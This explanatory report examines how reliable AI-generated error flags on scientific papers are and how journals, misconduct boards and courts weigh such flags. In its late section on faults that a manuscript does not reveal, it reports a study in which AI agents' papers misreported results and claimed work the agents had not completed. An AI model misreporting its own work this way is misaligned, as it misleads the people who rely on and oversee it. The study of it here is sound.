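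That arithmetic is correct, but it reveals a mistake only if the paper claims exact conservation for the increased shares and if nothing else in the method removes the leftover. A specialist can settle this by working through the equations. The first entry is harder to settle because it depends on how close a match must be to count as agreement.

### What a few checks can show

Torrey's checks do not give an error rate for the list, because he chose entries about papers he knew, and the two described here share an author and a subject. Even if he had drawn three entries at random and rejected all three, the true share of wrong entries could have been as low as 29%.

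Experts confirmed 83.2% of the flags in *To Err Is Human*. At that rate, roughly 150 of the 872 would be wrong. The actual number could be much higher or lower, since that study used a different model on machine-learning papers and asked only for objective mistakes. Handmer also claimed that the mistakes were major, and auditors are worse at judging severity than at finding errors.

A random sample would have been far more informative than either the announcement or the criticism. If independent astronomers had checked 100 randomly chosen entries and confirmed 80, readers would have known that the list's precision was probably between 71% and 87%. The check would also have shown whether most of the wrong entries were misreadings, which a better program might avoid, or differences of scientific opinion, which it might not.

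### Mistakes that specialists confirmed

Nature reported in August 2026 that other audits that year had found real faults, including some in decades-old papers and reference databases. A fault in a reference database can matter more than one in a single paper, because other researchers copy the wrong value into their own work. It is also fairly easy to confirm if the database cites the publication the value came from.

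One of the clearest successes came from cryptography. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had posted a paper, *SNARGs for NP from LWE*. A SNARG is a short proof that a computer can check quickly, for example to confirm that someone else ran a long calculation correctly. Guan and Yogev claimed to have built one for a very wide class of problems, whose security depends on a well-studied assumption that researchers expect to hold even against quantum computers. Earlier constructions needed idealised conditions, assumptions that are harder to test, or methods too demanding to use in practice. Other cryptographers celebrated the result.

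A few days later Guan announced that the proof had a flaw that the two of them did not know how to fix. They removed the main claim from the paper and kept the parts that still held. zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* explains that Google's Gemini model had found the flaw. Researchers had asked the model to review the paper, then to repeatedly criticise and revise its own review. Guan and Yogev co-authored the Google Research document that records the discovery.

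The case shows that a model can find a fatal flaw that specialists had missed in an important new paper, but not how often this happens. According to the Google document, the model also produced "noise", meaning less relevant objections, but the document does not make clear whether any of them were wrong. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, asks whether the method works on a large sample of papers and what its false positive rate is. In the firm's own audits, a second pass seemed to work better when a different model or agent did it, though the firm is unsure whether the effect is real.

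*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* describes a smaller experiment in which Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a professor at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar areas of mathematics. The AI flagged a mistake in five papers, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. Some of the findings were counterexamples, specific cases in which a published theorem is false.

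One of the five flags concerned Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper in *Semigroup Forum*. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of Theorem 17 described certain functions incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to be true. A co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. Because he found the mistake independently, this flag is better evidence that the model can find real errors than a flag Castillo-Ramirez judged only after reading the model's explanation.

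Five correct flags out of five are compatible with a true precision as low as about 48%. As Castillo-Ramirez says, the experiment also can't measure recall, because nobody knows what the AI missed in the other papers. But Castillo-Ramirez had only five flags to check in a few dozen papers, while the checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged 99.2% of papers. Each flag also took little time to check. If someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can check the claim in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper might take weeks.

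A confirmed counterexample may still do little damage to a paper. A mathematician who posts on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a document from a stranger with a counterexample to a lemma, a minor result used to prove a larger one. The counterexample was correct, but the lemma turned out to be unnecessary and the theorem it was meant to support survived. The stranger had missed a more basic mistake earlier in the paper, a misstated definition on which all the later results relied. The mathematician suspected that the stranger had used AI, and admitted that the journal's referee had apparently missed the mistake too.

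### Counterexamples in 793 mathematics papers

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and four colleagues looked for counterexamples on a much larger scale. Gehrunger describes the work in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from 793 papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples to them. They then sorted the papers by the severity of what the search found. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of papers:

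| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (36%) | 83 (61%) |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 183 (28%) | 30 (22%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30%) | 22 (16%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (6%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Total | 656 | 137 |

An edge case might be a theorem about "every whole number n" that fails when n is zero, although the author plainly meant positive numbers. Gehrunger led with the 6% of papers that had major errors, and wrote that the model "reported" them. Someone could have used the same results to announce that 64% of the earlier papers contained a false theorem, which would have been literally true if every counterexample was valid, but very misleading.

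How far we can trust the 6% depends on how the counterexamples were checked. Gehrunger writes that each one was "verified", but not whether by a person, a program or another language model. A program can check a numerical counterexample almost beyond doubt, but it can't tell whether the model extracted the theorem correctly. Many papers state a condition once, on the first page, and leave it out of the theorems that depend on it. A model that overlooks the condition can produce a valid counterexample to something the author never claimed, and a second model that sees only the extracted theorem would confirm it.

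The rate of major errors fell from 6% to 1.5%, but the later figure represents only two of 137 papers. If the rate had stayed at 6%, we would expect about eight papers with major errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 1%. The decline is therefore probably real, especially since edge cases and minor errors also became less common. Its size is uncertain, because the later result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 5%.

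Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. More than a quarter of new papers on arXiv acknowledged using AI in August and September, and colleagues have told him they now check their drafts this way. He also suggests that more of the recent papers may contain AI-generated arguments, where errors may be harder for a model to detect.

If authors are checking their drafts with models like GPT-6.1 Sol, that model's flag rate becomes a poorer measure of how many errors remain. Authors will have already fixed the mistakes that such models can find, so a paper could pass a later audit and still contain errors that both checks missed.

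### Reports that only the authors received

Google tried flagging possible mistakes to authors before they submitted their papers. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes the trial, which was held for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Authors could upload a draft and get a report within about a day. The report summarised the paper's contributions, then listed possible mistakes in particular lemmas and theorems, followed by typos. The tool, later named Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that followed several lines of reasoning at once and combined them, which the team says reduces false alarms.

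Authors opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. One author reported that PAT had found a bug that "made our proof entirely incorrect" and that the team had overlooked for months. Of the survey respondents who let Google publish their feedback, 97% found the report helpful and would use the tool again, and 81% said it had made their paper clearer.

These figures measure satisfaction, not precision. An author could call a report helpful even if it contained nine wrong flags and one that saved a proof. Just over 100 people answered the survey, and those who had received a useless report may have been less likely to reply or to let Google publish their answers. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff acknowledge that PAT sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, particularly when it misread complex notation or figures, but they say that authors could easily filter these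 out because they were experts in the subject.

The trial probably went well mainly because each flag went privately to the proof's author, who knew the proof better than anyone and wanted it to be right. A wrong flag took some of the author's time, but no editor, rival or employer saw it. If the same flag had appeared on a public website, the author would have had to write a defence.

Google also offered PAT to authors at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and reports that the tool found critical errors there too. Machine-learning papers often depend on experiments as well as proofs, so authors may need to rerun an experiment before they can dismiss a flag.

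PAT's recall on the mathematical errors in SPOT, Son and colleagues' collection of admitted mistakes, was 34% better than the underlying model achieved with a single request. This supports the idea that several lines of reasoning find more errors than one does, but the improvement alone does not establish PAT's recall. If the single request had found half of the errors, a 34% relative improvement would put PAT's recall at 67%, while an improvement of 34 percentage points would put it at 84%. Neither would be comparable with o3's 21.1% on SPOT, because that figure covered every kind of error.

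### When an AI model cannot reproduce a result

Some AI systems test a paper by trying to repeat its experiments instead of reading it for mistakes. In machine learning, they can do this entirely on computers. A failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper, even though this kind of test looks more objective than a language model's opinion.

*PaperBench*, a 2025 experiment by OpenAI researchers, shows why. The researchers asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 papers that ICML had selected for special presentation in 2024, writing the code from scratch. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On a small subset of the papers, machine-learning researchers earned about 41% after 48 hours of work. The OpenAI researchers had designed the test to measure the agents, and they attributed the failures to the agents, not to errors in the papers. Agents have improved a great deal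 since then, but a failure to reproduce a result can still come from either the agent or the paper.

An agent can fail to reproduce a result because the paper leaves out a setting, the data are private, a software library has changed, or the experiment needs more computing power than the agent has. The same code can also produce a different number because of random variation. Suppose that 5% of papers report a central result that is wrong, and that an agent fails to reproduce 95% of those and 50% of the sound ones. Only about 9% of its failures would then involve papers whose central result is wrong.

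A failed reproduction is much more informative when the investigator has run the authors' own code on the authors' own data. If the result differs from the paper's, and repeated runs with different random starting points don't explain the gap, something needs correcting. A specific line of code that contradicts the method described in the paper is even better evidence, since the authors can confirm or refute the discrepancy directly. A successful rerun doesn't prove that a paper is right, because faulty code will produce the same faulty result again.

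### Names, scores and labels

*Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a public catalogue of AI reviews of papers in biology and medicine, shows how to publish results more carefully. Before Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored each paper out of 10, the project removed the title, authors, institutions, journal and date to keep the model from simply rewarding famous names. The model may still have recognised some well-known papers from their text. The catalogue omits authors' names for randomly sampled papers, and a notice states that the scores are not a judgement of intent or misconduct. The team also reviewed 164 of its own papers in the same way, and the catalogue includes the authors' names for those.

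Authors who disagree with a review can ask for adjudication or point to supplementary material. They may well need to, because the model received only the main text of each paper, and biomedical researchers often put details of their methods in separate files. The model could therefore mark down a paper for omitting details that were in its supplement.

The project tested its scores on papers whose quality it treated as known. It reports 100% specificity in a test of 200 papers, using a threshold of 5 out of 10. Even if all 200 had been sound, that result would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.8%. The papers in such a test may also be easier to tell apart than ordinary ones.

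The catalogue's labels are worded less cautiously than its notice. Any score below 5 counts as a "strict failure" and any score below 6.5 as a "major flaw". Papers without funding averaged 5.44, which is in the "major flaw" range. A reader who sees that label beside a paper may not read that the score came from an automated screen of part of the text.

### Why some audits went better than others

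It is hard to tell how much of an audit's success came from good practice and how much from its subject. Most of the successes come from mathematics and neighbouring fields, where a single counterexample can settle an argument. Handmer's audit might have gone better if it had reported only contradictions that an astronomer could check in a few minutes, but there would still have been fewer of these to find in astrophysics than in mathematics. People also prefer to write about flags that turned out to be right. A mathematician who checked 30 papers and got five false alarms would have had less reason to publish an essay about it.

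Checkable claims and expert confirmation make it more likely that a published flag is right. Writing to authors first lets the people best placed to refute a flag do so before others see it, though it does not make the model more accurate. Careful wording limits the damage from wrong flags that get through these checks. Many flags on YesNoError's website lacked expert confirmation, and Handmer's list used the word "major" for at least one claim that a specialist considered defensible. Guan and Yogev's case was public almost from the start, but it ended well because the flaw was specific and they accepted it within days.

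Privacy also has a drawback. When authors fix a draft before submission, nobody else needs to know, but a private message about a published paper may lead to nothing, as statcheck's developers had found. Castillo-Ramirez describes a similar problem in mathematics, where specialists often know that a theorem is false but the published paper stays uncorrected. The essay proposes a public record linked to each paper, listing reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Readers could then tell confirmed errors from unconfirmed flags, but someone would have to check the reports.

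## When can a journal, university or court act on a flag?

A confirmed flag, such as a duplicated image, can be enough for a journal to retract a paper but too little for a university to find anyone guilty of misconduct. The journal has to decide whether readers can rely on the paper, while the university has to decide what a particular person did and in what state of mind. The same flag can also lead to a lawsuit, in which a court rules on the legal claims the parties bring, such as defamation or fraud against the government.

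### What a journal must establish

Retraction exists to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors", according to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025). An editor needs clear evidence that the findings are unreliable but doesn't have to find out who is to blame. In one week of September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed the retraction of a study in which sleuths had found signs of data tampering, and the retraction of a *Nature* paper by Oxford researchers for calculation errors.

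The 2025 guidance also covers how a paper was produced. Its grounds for retraction include unverifiable authorship, paper mill involvement and undisclosed use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A journal could therefore retract a machine-written paper even if every number in it were right. But the editor would first have to confirm that the authors used AI and should have disclosed it, and a detector's score can't prove either.

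COPE tells editors not to delay a retraction because the authors won't cooperate or because a university is still investigating. If resolving a credible concern will take several months, editors should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, welcomed this but wanted a deadline for publishing a retraction once the editor has decided to retract. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said cases vary too much for a fixed time frame. The guidance is advisory, so a slow journal can ignore it.

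When a publisher retracts hundreds of papers at once, some may be the work of honest authors. COPE now recommends offering those authors a new review before the retraction notices appear. This matters for paper mill screens because a few flags can lead a publisher to retract a whole conference volume.

COPE tells editors in separate guidance that a paper may need amending even if the university does not uphold the allegations. Once a university has established fraud, ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, the medical journal editors' rules, says editors can't assume the same author's other papers are valid and may ask the university to vouch for them.

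### The US standard for misconduct

For federally funded health research in the United States, the standard comes from HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a revised rule from the US health department. The university has to show that someone fabricated, falsified or plagiarised. Section 93.103, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, adds three requirements:

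1. The conduct was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community concerned.
2. The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
3. A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

The rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A researcher who pastes the wrong photograph into a figure without noticing is careless but not reckless in this sense. A researcher who publishes the lab's images after colleagues have warned that they are getting mixed up might be reckless.

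A case goes through up to three stages, which Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* lists as assessment, inquiry and investigation. At the assessment, an official uses readily available information to decide whether the allegation falls under the HHS rule and is credible and specific enough to pursue. The inquiry gathers preliminary evidence to see whether the allegation may have substance. Only the investigation can end in a finding of misconduct. The revised rule applies to proceedings that began on or after 1 January 2026. It lengthened the time limit for an inquiry from 60 to 90 days and for an investigation from 120 to 180, according to a list of changes from Cal Poly Humboldt (2026).

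Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. Ropes & Gray's *ORI Issues Final Changes to Research Misconduct Regulations* (2024) explains that ORI had proposed that universities decide whether an error was honest only at the investigation stage, but dropped this after objections. ORI's slides for COGR (2024), an association of research universities, list universities' discretion over honest error among the main changes. An author who can quickly show how a mistake happened may therefore avoid a full investigation. However, a university that wants to protect its reputation could accept a convenient explanation too early.

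The university has to prove misconduct, and missing records are not proof by themselves. Under the revised rule, they count as evidence of misconduct if the researcher knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over.

### Denmark's standard

Danish law requires intent or gross negligence, and the fault must also have been material to the research. The first condition is probably easier to meet than the American one, since people can be grossly negligent about a risk they never noticed. The second condition excludes faults that might otherwise count, such as false data in an unimportant passage.

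University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* (2026) describes two rulings on invented references, which show how much a finding of misconduct depends on the person's part in the fault. In February 2025 the Danish Board on Research Misconduct found that AI-generated references in a grant application were fabricated, but that the researchers had not committed misconduct. They had not written those passages, and they had followed their institution's guidelines for checking the application.

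In May 2025 the board reached the opposite conclusion about Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen. Bonde had submitted a journal manuscript containing ten fictitious passages and references, one of them to a work by "John Doe". The journal's editor noticed, and Bonde withdrew it. The board gave weight to the number of inventions and Bonde's experience.

Bonde disputes the ruling and has asked the board to reopen the case. In a legal opinion commissioned by Bonde, the law professor Rasmus Grønved Nielsen argues that "data" in the Danish law generally means primary sources, not literature cited as background. Thomas Riis, another law professor, answers that the term should be read broadly, based on the documents prepared with the law. If Nielsen is right, a reference checker's flags on background literature could hardly ever support a finding of fabrication, however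 many there were. A similar argument could arise in the United States, where fabrication means making up "data or results".

### What each kind of flag leaves out

Suppose a paper prints a p-value of .03, but statcheck calculates .06 from the printed test statistic and degrees of freedom. The journal still has to find out which of the three printed numbers is wrong and whether the paper's conclusion depends on it. If the raw data give .06 and the conclusion no longer holds, the journal can retract the paper. A misconduct committee would also need evidence that someone changed the number deliberately or recklessly, such as an earlier draft with the correct value.

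Committees can disagree about the same statistical evidence even when it is stronger. In three papers by the social psychologist Jens Förster, the averages of the experimental groups lay improbably close to a straight line. A University of Amsterdam committee decided that this didn't prove misconduct and recommended expressions of concern. In 2014 the Dutch national integrity board concluded from the statistics that someone must have manipulated the data. Förster denied doing so, and the original questionnaires no longer existed. A very small probability can rule out chance without showing who altered the data.

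When an image is duplicated, the missing evidence is usually the original file and a record of who made the figure. Sweden's National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof) faced this problem when it examined two papers co-authored by Anders Hagfeldt, then rector of Uppsala University, after a complaint from Leonid Schneider, who runs the blog For Better Science. The board concluded that someone had either invented or improperly altered the data in one figure, but could not tell which without the raw data, according to the translation in For Better Science's *Swedish rector Anders Hagfeldt pronounced innocent of papermilling* (2023). In *Beslut i fråga om oredlighet i forskning* (2023), the board ruled that Hagfeldt had not committed misconduct. The blog is hostile to that ruling, but the two findings are consistent, because a co-author is not necessarily responsible for a false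 figure.

A committee also cannot fill the gap with general statistics about duplications. Suppose that 60% of images with copied bands were deliberate fakes. The case against every author of such an image would then seem to meet the "more likely than not" standard, and a university that reasoned this way would wrongly find two in five of them guilty. The university needs evidence about the particular author, such as image files that show the editing step by step.

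Often no one has taken even the first step of confirming that a fault flagged by a language-model auditor exists. The flag may also describe a scientific disagreement, which is how Torrey saw the dispute over whether simulated galaxies matched observations. Under the US rule, an honest difference of opinion is not misconduct, no matter how much more evidence is gathered.

### From blog post to settlement at Dana-Farber

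On 2 January 2024, Sholto David reported on the blog For Better Science that papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston contained duplicated and altered images. The institute's chief executive and other senior researchers were among the authors. David had found the problems by eye and with Imagetwin, and other people had already posted some of them on PubPeer.

Three weeks later Dana-Farber announced that it was seeking to retract six papers and correct 31. It had been reviewing some of them before David's post. Barrett Rollins, its research integrity officer, said that image discrepancies alone were not evidence of an intent to deceive. He was right, though his institute had an interest in making that distinction.

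In April 2024 David sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a case on the US government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The law covers false statements that matter to a payment, if the recipient knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In December 2025 Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million. It admitted spending money from six federal grants on research that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. David's share was about $2.6 million.

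The settlement is strong evidence that the images were wrong, since Dana-Farber admitted they were. It did not establish misconduct by any of the authors David had written about, and no judge or jury tested the evidence. The settlement gives other sleuths a financial reason to sue. They can still do so under the False Claims Act, since Retraction Watch reported in September 2026 that a court had upheld such whistleblower suits.

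### A detector's flag at Dartmouth

*Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* (Williams, 2026) describes a case in which a university committee relied on better evidence instead of the flag. In September 2026 Dartmouth's president asked five people to review how the provost, Santiago Schnell, had used AI in his publications. Their report, *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (Dartmouth College, 2026), states that they did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to decide the question.

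They relied on emails, publishers' policies and logs of Schnell's conversations with Claude on the college's account. The logs showed that he had asked the model to correct the files of a chemistry paper, revise a figure and look for scientific problems. Schnell had not disclosed this use to the publisher. He told the president that he had followed older author instructions and that disclosure "would have been the best approach", but the committee found that the publisher had required it since at least 2023. The committee also found a second violation in an opinion piece for the *Washington Post* and concluded that he had not been forthcoming. Schnell resigned in October.

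The committee was not following Dartmouth's procedures for misconduct complaints and did not recommend discipline. It noted that Schnell had not provided logs from his personal accounts or met its members to discuss his writings when asked. Its findings concern disclosure and honesty about AI use, so they don't suggest that the chemistry is wrong. They also can't show how accurate the detector was, because the committee chose writings it already had records of AI use for. Most committees won't have such records, particularly when an author has used a private account.

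### Accusations that failed

In 2026 someone complained to Npof about *The AI Paradox*, a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. The complaint listed six references to works that did not exist and alleged that AI had written parts of the text. According to PCh24.pl's *Szwecja ma swoją Mróz-Gorgoń* (2026), Dignum said that a program had damaged the references when converting them, and that AI had only polished the English, in at most 10% of the text. Npof dismissed the case in September, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

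The dismissal means there is no finding of misconduct against Dignum. It doesn't settle how the references went wrong, though the bibliography files or earlier drafts might show that.

A board may also reject a complaint because the matter is outside its remit. Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (2026) describes a professor who admitted that AI had written part of an appendix to an expert opinion, sent a revised version, then gave up the assignment and the fee. Npof rejected that case as well, although nobody disputed that AI had been used.

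PubPeer comments do not amount to a case against each author. In Npof's *Beslut om oredlighet i forskning* (2023), the board cleared 14 researchers after a complaint about 14 papers. The complainant had specified no suspicions beyond those in the PubPeer comments.

Uppsala University's *Fewer research misconduct cases but recurrent patterns remain* (2025) reports that Npof decided 42 cases in 2024. The board found misconduct in 11, cleared the researchers in 16 and dismissed 15. Five cases involved serious but unintentional deviations from good practice, so those complaints had identified a real fault but not misconduct.

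In 1994 the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found that the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data, partly because the final digits of numbers in her notebooks did not look random. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits, but honest rounding or uneven recording of counts can produce similar patterns. In 1996 an appeals panel rejected all 19 charges. It found the statistical analysis and the forensic study of the notebooks unconvincing, and concluded that ORI had not proved its case by a preponderance of the evidence.

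### *Gino v. Harvard* and the risk of defamation

A critic who publicly accuses a researcher on the basis of a flag can be sued even if no misconduct committee hears the case. The leading recent example is Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons. In 2021 they reported concerns about data in four papers to Harvard Business School, where Francesca Gino, a co-author of the papers, was a professor. Harvard's investigators compared the published data with earlier versions of the files and concluded that Gino had committed misconduct. The bloggers published their analyses in June 2023, after Harvard had put Gino on leave.

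Gino, who denies falsifying data, sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million that August. On 11 September 2024, a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed all her claims against the bloggers and her defamation claims against Harvard. The judge allowed her claim that Harvard had broken her contract to go ahead.

Under US law, only a false statement of fact can be defamatory. An opinion is generally protected if the writer accurately discloses the facts behind it, because readers can then judge it for themselves. Data Colada's posts linked to the data, showed which rows seemed out of place, and explained how a record inside an Excel file suggested that someone had moved them. The judge treated their conclusion that the data were fraudulent as an interpretation of that evidence. The judge also considered Gino a public figure, so she would have to show that her critics knew their statements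 were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

The ruling did not decide whether Gino had falsified anything. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, and that August it countersued, alleging that she had given its investigators a falsified data file. She has continued to maintain her innocence.

Many automated flags would have weaker legal protection than Data Colada's posts. A flag that reads "Likely fraudulent: 92%" gives readers no evidence to examine. Adding "in our opinion" wouldn't help much if readers would assume the number rested on undisclosed evidence. A claim that a cited work does not exist is a statement of fact, not an opinion. Someone who publishes thousands of flags from a tool known to be wrong a third of the time might also find it harder to deny being reckless.

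Even a successful defence is expensive. The bloggers waited 13 months for the dismissal, and supporters donated more than $300,000 for their legal costs. Critics elsewhere may also face criminal complaints. A Marseille prosecutor found no grounds to prosecute Elisabeth Bik after complaints by the French microbiologist Didier Raoult, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2024). Another sleuth was convicted of defamation months before a computing society withdrew works for "citation falsification", according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025).

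### The load on integrity offices

The US rule in the eCFR requires a university to respond to every allegation within its responsibility in a "thorough, competent, objective" way. A PubPeer comment doesn't trigger this duty unless someone brings it directly to an official's attention, but a language model can write the email to that official as easily as it can produce the flag.

A big university might publish 5,000 papers in a year. At the cost and flag rate reported in *To Err Is Human*, someone could check them all for under $2,500 and get about 23,300 flags. If an integrity officer spent 15 minutes on each flag, the work would take about 5,800 hours, or more than three full-time staff for a year. Most of the flags would not be allegations of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so the officer could reject them at the assessment stage, but someone would still have to read them.

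There is little evidence that this has already happened. The Swedish board received 32 new cases in 2024, fewer than in previous years, although cheap auditors were only starting to appear then. In August 2026 the head of its secretariat, Jonas Jeppson, told reporters that cases involving irregular references were increasing. That suggests more work for the board, but the increase could come from authors using chatbots carelessly, and his remark does not imply that machines wrote the complaints.

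Journals have better evidence of machine-written criticism. In 2025 the malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour and the statistician Matthew Rudd became suspicious of a letter attacking one of their papers because it cited their earlier work for claims they had never made. They studied letters to the editor across medical journals and found that authors who had suddenly become prolific made up about 3% of recent letter writers but wrote 22% of the letters. A sudden burst of letters doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, and a letter to a journal is not a misconduct complaint. But editors have to spend time on each letter, and a fluent one with false references takes longer to dismiss than an obviously bad one.

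## What safeguards should come before trust and action?

When a tool flags a paper, people must decide whether to believe the flag, how the author can dispute it, and what a journal or university should do about it. These decisions need different safeguards. For example, good accuracy figures help an editor decide whether to believe a flag, but they don't give a wrongly accused author a way to reply.

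### Trusting a flag

Toolmakers should publish precision and recall separately for each field and type of fault, because one overall figure can hide large differences. To measure precision, they can run the tool on randomly chosen papers, draw a random sample of its flags, and have experts who did not build the tool check whether each sampled flag is correct.

Recall is harder to measure because someone has to search for faults in papers that the tool passed. The example tool caught 180 of the 200 faulty papers among 10,000, leaving 20 among the 9,330 it did not flag. Experts who read 300 of these unflagged papers would have about an even chance of finding no faults. If they found none, up to 1% of the unflagged papers, or about 93, could still be faulty, so recall could be as low as 66%. Planted-error tests take less work, but they are informative only if the planted errors resemble real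 ones.

Tools designed to check the same thing can give different results. Eckmann, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Use as directed?*, compared 11 tools that check whether papers report things like blinding, open code and sample size calculations. They tested most of them on 1,500 random biomedical papers and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect tool. At finding mentions of software, SoftCite scored 0.87 and SciScore 0.27, probably because SciScore missed software mentioned outside the methods section or absent from its reference list. At finding contaminated cell lines, SciScore had high precision and low recall, while PCLDetector had the reverse, so an editor would choose SciScore to avoid false alarms and PCLDetector to avoid missing cases.

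Some of the researchers had developed tools in the comparison, so they hid from the human checkers which tools had disagreed about a paper. They advise users to validate a tool on their own papers, and they advise regular users to check about 10% of its reports by hand. They also note that some tools report an item as missing without checking whether the paper needed it.

An accuracy figure can go out of date quickly. Eckmann and colleagues want toolmakers to use a stable version of any language model and to repeat the validation whenever the tool or the model changes. Accuracy can also depend on which models authors use. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested screening on journal abstracts rewritten by language models and found that its reliability could collapse after a single model release. The published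 record should therefore state which model the tool runs on and which models produced any test material. It should also include the exact prompt, because one model caught three times as many planted errors in astrophysics papers when given more detailed instructions. Authors can also tailor a paper to a checker, and *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that stylistic rewriting alone can raise the scores AI reviewers give.

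### When a second model helps

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its being a different model. A weaker outside model did no better than the original. Song's earlier work found that a second round of review by the same model produced 62% more false positives without finding more errors.

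The mixed pair's advantage is in recall. Acting only on flags that both models raise would instead improve precision, but the gain would be limited because AI reviewers tend to make the same points. For recall, a second tool is worth paying for if it finds errors the first one misses. In Litvak's test, the commercial tool Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught, but it was expensive per error found.

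### Faults that a manuscript does not reveal

A second model can't help if the necessary evidence is not in the manuscript. For *Into the Unknown*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each write 15 follow-ups to existing scientific papers and submit their code and logs with each one. An AI judge examined the papers, code and logs, and failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed.

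In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the results and gave typical examples. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten runs when there had been nine. Someone reading only the manuscript could not detect either fault, because 400 rounds is as plausible as 320. Lee and colleagues did not test how many of the faults such a reader would catch, so the study shows that such faults exist but not what share of them a manuscript check would miss. Its failure rate also can't be applied to papers by human researchers.

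The figure of 114 depends partly on which model judged the papers. Each paper was graded on about 18 items, on average, and failed if it missed any one of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria, and it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. They did not determine which model's grades were closer to an expert's view.

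Reported results can be hard to check even when the agent's files are available. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 results by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 were real numbers from those files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six had no source. Searching the files for each number would therefore accept most of the unsupported results. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with its label in the files. It certified 85 results, of which 78 were right.

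The program and a language model each judged the same 129 results. About 89% of the results that each accepted were right, but of the 52 that both accepted, 51 were right. Combining them is a better use of a second check than asking two similar models, because the program and the model judge a match in different ways.

But the program certified only about a quarter of the results, and most of the results it could not certify were properly supported. If an editor treated every "not verified" result as a flag, most of the flags would be wrong.

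A second model can help with a dispute about the text, such as whether an equation follows from the one before. Only the study's records can show whether the researchers did what the paper describes. An expert has to decide whether an unusual method is normal in the field and whether the conclusion still holds despite the mistake.

### Contesting a flag

An author can answer a flag only if it identifies the passage, number or image and explains what seems wrong. A flag that reads "statistical anomaly, high risk" is too vague to rebut. If the flag identifies a mean that seems impossible given the number of answers, the author can reply that the mean was based on more answers than were used in the tool's calculation.

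Explaining flags also teaches cheats what to avoid, so some journals don't tell authors when a paper mill screen flags their paper. A journal can reasonably keep a score secret while it decides whether to look more closely. But before it rejects or retracts a paper, it should show the author specific evidence that is convincing without the score.

Critics should normally send a flag to the author privately and allow a fixed time for a reply, perhaps two weeks. This warning could let a dishonest author destroy or invent records, but so could a public post, and the critic can save copies of the paper and its public data beforehand. A critic who suspects fabrication should go to the university first, because its integrity office can secure laboratory records before telling the researcher.

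Private notice also leaves readers unwarned while the critic waits for a reply, but the two-week deadline is short compared with the average of 34 months between publication and retraction that Mo and colleagues report. If the author doesn't reply in time, the critic can publish the evidence and mention that the author didn't respond. If patients could be harmed in the meantime, the critic should immediately alert the journal and anyone relying on the paper for treatment advice.

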